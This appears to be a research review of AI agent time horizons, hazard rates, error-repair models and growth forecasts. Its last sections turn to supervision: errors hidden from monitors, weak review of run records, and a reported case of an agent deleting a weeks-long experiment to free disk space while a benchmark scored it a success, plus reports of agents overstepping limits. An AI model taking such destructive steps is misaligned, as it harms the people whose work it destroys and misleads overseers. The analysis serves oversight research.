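Ord accepted the correction in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also noted that κ had barely changed as models improved over the years. Nearly all of the progress was in the scale, meaning that newer models had a lower hazard throughout a task.

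Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon. A low, humanlike κ would produce that pattern, yet the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models. Ord suspects the mismatch is noise, since there isn't much data on any one model.

METR's original curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, but this isn't evidence for a constant hazard rate, because METR's curve also has a falling hazard whenever b is below 1. The two curves differ most at very high success rates. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under METR's, and that the data can't show which is right.

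### Why a falling hazard may not mean recovery

A falling hazard can have causes other than error correction. An agent that has worked on a task for hours may have learned how its surroundings behave and which approaches fail. The early steps may also be the hardest. An agent that misunderstands the instructions will fail however long the task is, while one that understands them may have little trouble afterwards.

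But the curve could also fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. An agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It never corrects an error, and its hazard rate on each kind of task never changes.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
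|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 10% |

The hazard appears to fall from 50% to 10% only because nearly all of the agent's successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. Demographers have known about this effect since the 1970s, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* applies it to time horizons and argues that results from a collection of different tasks can't show whether the hazard falls within each task or only appears to fall because some tasks are easier than others.

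In METR's data, tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts per task, so if GPT-5 had a 50% chance on every one of these tasks, it would have succeeded every time on only one in 64. Differences between tasks must therefore explain at least part of why κ is below 1, and could explain all of it.

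METR also combined human testers with different skills, which makes the hazard appear to fall for the same reason that combining tasks does. Kwa and colleagues found that many people failed because they lacked the right expertise or gave up, sometimes because the payment scheme rewarded them for moving on quickly. Such failures can happen on short tasks as well as long ones, which flattens the curve and lowers κ. The lower κ for people, 0.37 compared with 0.6 for agents, is therefore weak evidence that people correct their errors better.

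### What recovery does to the hazard rate

Better recovery from errors doesn't necessarily make the hazard, the chance that an agent still working will fail at the next step, fall as a task goes on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which an agent's work is sound, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. At each step, sound work becomes contaminated with probability q. Contaminated work becomes sound again with probability r, or becomes beyond repair with probability b, in which case the whole task fails.

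With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, an agent that starts with sound work gets these results:

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Still going after 100 steps | Hazard rate per step in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.3% |

Recovery greatly raises the success rate. But in all three cases, the hazard starts at zero, because an error needs time to do damage, then rises and levels off. Recovery at a steady rate lowers the hazard throughout the task, so in Hamilton's analysis it would appear mainly as a change in the scale rather than in κ. The hazard would keep falling within a task only if the agent got better at avoiding or fixing errors as it went along.

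Recovery can therefore improve a lot while κ stays the same. The falling hazard that Hamilton measured across models could come partly from better recovery or entirely from fewer errors, and the curves don't show which.

Some evidence even suggests that an agent's risk of failure rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that failures accelerated as agents took more steps. Earlier errors may be one cause. In experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a record full of mistakes led models to make more. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which GPT-4's edits to programs eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Difficulty could also explain the lower rate, because edits are more likely to fail in programs that are hard to edit.

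These findings don't necessarily contradict Hamilton's, which come from comparing different tasks and measuring their length in human time. An agent's failure rate could rise with each step of a run even though the curve for a collection of tasks falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* recommends running the same agent on the same task many times to hold difficulty constant. If researchers also recorded when each error occurred and whether the agent fixed it, as Duan and colleagues did, they could measure directly whether recovery improves during a task.

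## How suddenly autonomous behavior could appear under each answer

How much warning people get before agents can work alone for long periods depends on how fast the agents' abilities improve and in how many domains at once. Whether error-handling is one general capacity mainly affects the number of domains. A general capacity could improve slowly in every domain, while a skill that works only in programming could improve within months. Speed depends more on how repairs add up over a long task.

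### How repairs lengthen the horizon

Suppose an agent errs on a share e of its steps and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any damage. If a single unrepaired error ruins the task, then

chance of completing n steps = (1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

Setting this chance to 50% gives the horizon in steps:

horizon = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e × (1 − c)) ≈ 0.69 / (e × (1 − c))

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula without repairs (c = 0) to explain why horizons have grown exponentially. Error rates tend to fall by a constant factor each time computing power grows by a constant factor. Developers have increased computing power exponentially, so each year the error rate falls by about the same proportion and the horizon grows by about the same multiple.

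The table shows what repairs add for an agent that errs on 1% of its steps.

| Share of errors repaired (c) | 50% horizon in steps | Success on a 100-step task | Success on a 1,000-step task | Unrepaired errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69 | 37% | Under 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 61% | 0.7% | 50 |
| 0.9 | 693 | 90% | 37% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 6,931 | 99% | 90% | 1 |

Repairing half of all errors instead of none doubles the horizon, while going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten, so steady progress in repair can look like an acceleration. If the share of errors repaired (c) rose by ten percentage points a year from 0.5, the horizon would go from 139 steps to 173, 231, 347 and 693, and would have no limit in the fifth year. If the share of unrepaired errors halved each year instead, the horizon would double each year. Duan and colleagues found that a newer version of Claude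 recovered from more of its errors than an older one, but two data points are too few to distinguish between these patterns.

The breadth of the capacity matters when a task spans domains. Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of steps. Half the steps are programming, where it repairs 99% of its errors, and half are contract work, where it repairs 50%. The rate of unrepaired errors is 0.01 × (0.01 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.00255 per step, which gives a horizon of about 272 steps. Repairing every programming error would raise the horizon to only 277 steps, while repairing 90% of contract errors would raise it to about 1,260. If one capacity let the agent repair 99% of its errors in both domains, the horizon would be 6,931 steps.

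The formula treats every step as equally hard, which real tasks don't satisfy. In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton, a researcher at the AI alignment organisation ARC, proposes an alternative in which the hardest subtask decides the outcome. Imagine drawing m random numbers for the model and t for the task, where t grows in proportion to the task's length. The model succeeds if it has the largest number, so

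success rate = m / (m + t)

This predicts that b, the slope of METR's success curves, should be about 1. For the 14 models Hilton checked, it was between 0.71 and 1.13. Hilton notes that this version ignores failures on the easier subtasks, just as a constant hazard rate ignores recovery. If an agent fails because of the hardest subtask, repairing more of its slips on other subtasks will hardly lengthen its horizon.

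### When repairs need repairs

So far repairs have cost nothing. Suppose instead that the agent catches every error, but each repair takes k steps and the agent can err on those steps too. A task of n steps produces n × e errors, whose repairs take n × ek steps. Those steps produce further errors, and so on:

total steps = n + n(ek) + n(ek)² + … = n / (1 − ek)

The total grows without limit as ek approaches 1. If a repair takes 50 steps, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps does twice the minimum work. At 1.9% it does 20 times the minimum, and at 2% it creates new work as fast as it finishes the old, so the expected total is infinite. An agent limited to three times the minimum would typically run out of steps at 1.9% but finish at 1.3%, so in this case a modest improvement does turn failure into success.

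The ratio of total steps to n is the same for short and long tasks, so an agent below the threshold that catches every error could finish a task of any length, given enough time. If it misses even a few errors, its horizon is finite. With e at 1%, repairs of 50 steps and 1% of errors uncaught, the horizon is about 3,500 steps, half of what it would be if repairs took no steps.

A threshold like this doesn't require a single capacity, because each domain has its own e and k. Rerunning a program takes seconds, while repeating a laboratory experiment may take weeks. A general improvement in repair would push some domains over the threshold long before others, unless they all started equally close to it.

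Separate abilities can also produce a jump. Suppose a repair requires detection, localization and correction, and the agent succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 10% of the time, so it completes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1% of repairs. Raising correction to 90% lifts this to 72.9%. Earlier work on the other two abilities would have seemed nearly useless, because with correction at 10%, raising both from 50% to 90% only lifts the repair rate from 2.5% to 8.1%.

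This jump is only as sudden as the improvement in the last ability. With e at 1%, a ninefold increase in the repair rate, from 8.1% to 72.9%, lengthens the horizon only about 3.4 times, from 75 steps to 256. The jump would also occur only in domains where the other two abilities were already in place.

### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is faster than exponential when each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the previous one, ten doublings would take about 26 months, instead of the 40 months they would take at a constant four months each. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 / 0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite 40 months after the start.

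Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider it plausible that AI's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete, will grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up AI research. Their *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. If that means an infinite time horizon, exponential growth would never reach it, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point.

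Their other argument is that each doubling of the horizon requires less improvement in skills than the last. Lifland, replying to Hilton, writes that a ten-hour programming task often needs much more high-level planning, investigation of subtle bugs and consistent error correction than a one-hour task. But someone who could already make steady progress for a million years would need hardly any new skills to continue for ten million. If the missing skills work in every domain, as general replanning would on the single-capacity or component view, horizons in many domains could start growing faster at about the same time.

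The argument from infinite horizons is the weaker of the two. An AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite 50% horizon, since people's own success rates also fall as tasks get longer. AI Futures Project acknowledges that the argument depends on how a horizon is defined, and its model lets users choose exponential growth instead. When a reader objected that any finite system must have a finite horizon, AI Futures Project agreed that exponential trends are much more common but still expected this one to be an exception.

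Hilton doubts that any practical system is perfectly reliable. An agent that completes 99% of million-year tasks should complete ten in a row only 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. The horizon in the repair formula is also finite as long as any errors go unrepaired. This is a good argument against infinite horizons, but horizons could still grow faster than exponentially for years before levelling off.

Hilton also questions the skills argument. A ten-million-year project may be harder than ten separate million-year projects because someone has to combine ten intricate results. He compares the argument to saying that it should be easier to raise a chess program's rating from 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, because the program has already learned the important skills. Lifland thinks the comparison fails because a rating of 3400 is far beyond any human, while an agent with a million-year horizon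 would only be working at about the level of a top human. Neither has data on tasks nearly this long, so both rely on intuition.

In 2025, Hilton attributed the recent steepening of the existing trend to developers having just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning models. He wrote that the boost from this training should fade once developers spend as much on it as on older methods. He also gave a theoretical reason to expect exponential growth. If a task is twice as long, a model in training gets feedback half as often, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the computing power. He considered it unreasonable to put more than about 5% weight on a faster-than-exponential fit to the measurements available then.

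AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo and Lifland would expect a shorter doubling time, but a single step from one exponential rate to a faster one would look the same over so short a period.

AI's progress in mathematics has since made Hilton less sure. He quotes Noam Brown's estimate that AI's horizon in mathematics had grown about tenfold a year, from school problems that take an expert seconds to olympiad problems that take around 100 minutes. On that trend, Brown expected a solution to something like a Millennium Prize Problem no earlier than 2028, but it came much sooner. Hilton writes that if this break in the trend is carefully confirmed, it would be substantial evidence against his argument and change how quickly he expects AI to surpass people in other fields.

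Confirming this would take some care, because people publicise the hardest problems that AI solves, which makes its typical performance look better than it is. Models may also have used far more computing power on these problems than on earlier ones. One reply to Hilton points out that Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability shows no obvious acceleration, apart from a possible jump with GPT-6 Astra. Hilton answers that the human time horizon could accelerate even if that index rises in a straight line.

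Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes what may be the clearest case of acceleration, on large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, such as building a replacement for existing software. It estimates that public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks in March 2026, about 20 times longer than on tasks like METR's. Its author had expected a horizon only about four times longer.

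The explanation is that an agent can repair its mistakes. It can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and start again, so a bad decision rarely ruins the work. Redwood Research argues that agents which keep noticing and fixing their mistakes can have a practically infinite horizon, and that this makes each doubling of the horizon easier than the last. This is close to the case above, where the agent catches every error and task length no longer matters.

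The estimates are rough and rest on demonstrations and the author's own trials, in which agents did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on each of two software projects, though the code was low quality and had various bugs. For the end of 2026, the post predicted a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of something more like hours or days. If unrepaired errors occurred at a constant rate, the 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon. The predicted gap is much larger, which suggests that some tasks contain a problem the agent can't repair however long it keeps trying.

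### Whether a longer task is a harder task

All these arguments depend on how difficulty grows with length. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. In their simpler version,

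log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ of human time)

where a reflects the ability of the model and β is the same for all models. The data determine the shape of f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method amounts to making f a straight line.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If difficulty rose only a quarter as fast with length in the flat stretch, a gain in ability that doubles the horizon elsewhere would multiply it by 16 there, from 2 minutes to 32, so the horizon would jump without a jump in ability.

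The new curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's approach did on every measure Nguyen and Fithian used. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their separate estimates of ability, once rescaled, almost match METR's published horizons, so METR's graph may track ability well even where its horizon values are wrong.

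In these terms, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the curve to flatten for very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect it to stay straight beyond the current limit of about 30 hours, and say it could become unusually flat or steep. If it became steep, horizons would stall while ability kept rising. Forecasters who watch only the horizon could therefore be wrong in either direction.

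### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models in general. Wei and colleagues (2022) described "emergent abilities", missing in smaller models, that appear suddenly as models and their training data grow. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that others use the word for any ability that developers didn't explicitly train, such as reasoning by analogy. An ability can be emergent in that sense and still improve slowly, so a report of "emergence" may not mean that the ability appeared suddenly.

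Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that the jumps might come from how researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that all-or-nothing scores can jump while the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. As the chance of getting each token right rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%, the score rises from 11% to 35%, 60% and 90%.

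An agent's task resembles a very long answer of this kind. In the table of repair rates, increasing the rate from 50% to 99% raises success on a 1,000-step task from under 1% to 90%. Fogelson and colleagues show that the same progress can look limited or unlimited depending on the metric. In their hypothetical example, an engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours sees accuracy creep towards 100%, while one who wants it to run for as long as possible sees the horizon keep growing. Someone who reviewed the agent in the table every 100 steps would see success rise from 90% to 99%, and could easily miss that the horizon had grown tenfold.

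Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, whether or not the score is smooth. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that smooth metrics remove some jumps but not others. For instance, repeated training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two distinct groups, as one would expect if a model either acquires the ability or doesn't.

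*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that agents worked reliably on puzzles, navigation and chains of tool use up to a certain complexity, and then their performance collapsed over a narrow range. An agent's picture of the situation generally went wrong before it took an invalid action. Changing the model changed the complexity at which performance collapsed, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

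Independent errors that build up gradually would give a gentler decline. The threshold for repairs could produce a sharp one, since more complex tasks may make each repair longer, but the study doesn't test that explanation. Even with a sharp boundary between tasks, the range of tasks that agents can do grows gradually if each new model moves the boundary a little. Any particular task may still go from hopeless to reliable within one or two models.

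For someone supervising agents, a jump that comes from the metric is still a real change in what the agents can do, because a company that delegates whole projects needs the agent to finish them. Smooth measurements are useful mainly for predicting the change. Testers could plant 100 errors in short tasks and count the repairs. If each test took 50 steps, this would need 5,000 steps, while 20 runs at a horizon of 6,931 steps would need almost 140,000. But agents may spot planted errors more easily than their own, so the tests could overstate the repair rate.

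### Which domains come first

All three views predict that agents will first work alone for long periods on tasks where mistakes are easy to check for, so seeing this happen would not show which view is right. Hilton expects formal fields such as mathematics to be well ahead, because developers can train on automatic checks, as they did with board games and video games. Tasks with vague goals or slow real-world feedback could lag by two to five years or more, while developers build the means to collect expensive training data.

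A writer for Redwood Research distinguishes tasks the agent can check as it works, tasks developers can check in training but the agent can't easily check, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. The writer thinks the agent's own ability to check makes the largest difference. On this account, training on verified answers isn't enough, because the agent also needs a way to find its errors while it works.

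Observations of agents fit this. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports that software engineering agents often overlook their mistakes but recover anyway, because the programs they run expose the errors. Agents that work through a terminal notice more of their mistakes but stay stuck. *ASIWorld* (2026) placed agents in a simulated survival world, where most eventually got past explicit errors, though often only after much trial and error. One model's attempts to choose a site were rejected 468 times before seven succeeded. Agents did worse at preparing for later stages and remembering final details, which no error message prompted them to do.

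Management, law and much scientific judgment would come later. According to the Redwood Research post, models' judgment in such areas is often poor, doesn't transfer well between domains and improves much more slowly than their general skill as agents. These are one person's impressions from working with the models, but they match the weak transfer researchers have found between unrelated domains.

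Even without a shared capacity, early success in programming could speed up progress in other domains by accelerating AI research. A writer at Redwood Research thinks relatively little of that research is cheap to check, because testing an idea often requires an expensive training run and choosing the idea requires judgment. Even so, the writer raised their estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, partly because of progress on easily checked programming tasks. If AI research were fully automated, many domains could improve quickly one after another, and people would have little more warning than if they had all improved together.

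### Whether tests in one domain warn about others

On the single-capacity view, a test of error repair in programming gives early warning for other domains. Supervisors could measure repair where it is easiest to measure and expect it to appear elsewhere once agents had the necessary knowledge and tools. But the warning would apply to every domain at once, so law firms, hospitals and power companies might all have to revise their supervision within the same few months.

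Under the component view, the warning depends on which stage has improved. If detection improves first, agents in every domain may at least stop and ask for help with errors they can't fix. If replanning improves first, agents will get past more obstacles without necessarily knowing what went wrong. A programming test would have to score the stages separately to distinguish these cases.

If the domain-bound view is correct, a good result in programming is weak evidence of ability in contracts, so each field needs its own tests. Autonomy would usually arrive field by field. The exception is work that combines several fields, where the weakest field limits the horizon. In the earlier example, raising the repair rate in contracts from 50% to 99% would raise the horizon on the mixed task from 272 steps to 6,931. Supervisors who had watched only the mixed task would see very little progress until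 the last weak field improved.

Tools for finding agents' errors may carry over to new domains better than the view suggests. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* presents Scout, a small model trained to locate mistakes in software engineering and computer use. Scout could also locate failures in scientific data analysis, which it had never seen in training. Using Scout to choose among an agent's attempts raised success on those tasks from 50.1% to 53.2%. This is some evidence that part of the ability to locate errors is general. However, the gain was small, and the scientific tasks were bioinformatics analyses, which may have a lot in common with the programming in Scout's training.

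### What supervisors lose when failures disappear

When an agent gets stuck, a person gets involved again. In the table, the agent that repairs nothing has 100 unrepaired errors in 10,000 steps, and each may prompt someone to look at what it has been doing. The agent that repairs 99% of its errors leaves only one unrepaired, so its work is much better, but people see far less of it.

The failures that remain may also be harder to see. Suppose that out of 1,000 errors, 900 are visible because they produce an error message, and 100 are hidden. An agent that repairs half of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones leaves 450 visible and 100 hidden, so 18% of the remaining errors are hidden. If it learns to repair 99% of the visible errors, 9 visible and 100 hidden ones remain. Failures have fallen by 80%, but 92% of those left are hidden. If the agent's success leads people to give it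 ten times as much work, the number of hidden errors also grows tenfold.

Fogelson and colleagues also point out that expected harm can grow while the failure rate falls. If harmful behaviour becomes half as frequent each year but each case does three times as much damage, because people trust more capable models with more, expected harm grows by half each year.

An agent's repair can itself cause harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks of computation. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the agent finished the task. Better general replanning would make such agents better at removing obstacles, but not at recognising which ones to leave alone. OpenAI has reported that some of its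 agents overstepped their limits, and has named over-persistence as a possible cause.

Today, the record of a run often contains evidence that supervisors could use to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model annotated 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through the run, which would have left plenty of time to step in. But the study covers only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence and succeed.

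Reading these records is hard to scale because people can't check every run of hundreds of steps, and general-purpose models are still poor substitutes. In the Scout study, the best of six strong models found the first mistake in 26.8% of software engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and all six did worse on longer runs. The record also contains less evidence when an agent recovers without any visible sign that it recognised the error, as Duan and colleagues observed.

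Undoing the agent's work is a limited fallback. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the restored agent would have made the same mistake again. Independent checks against the original task, or against the actual state of the files and services involved, would have caught more of the failures. These checks don't depend on the agent getting stuck or reporting a problem, so they would still work after agents had stopped doing either.
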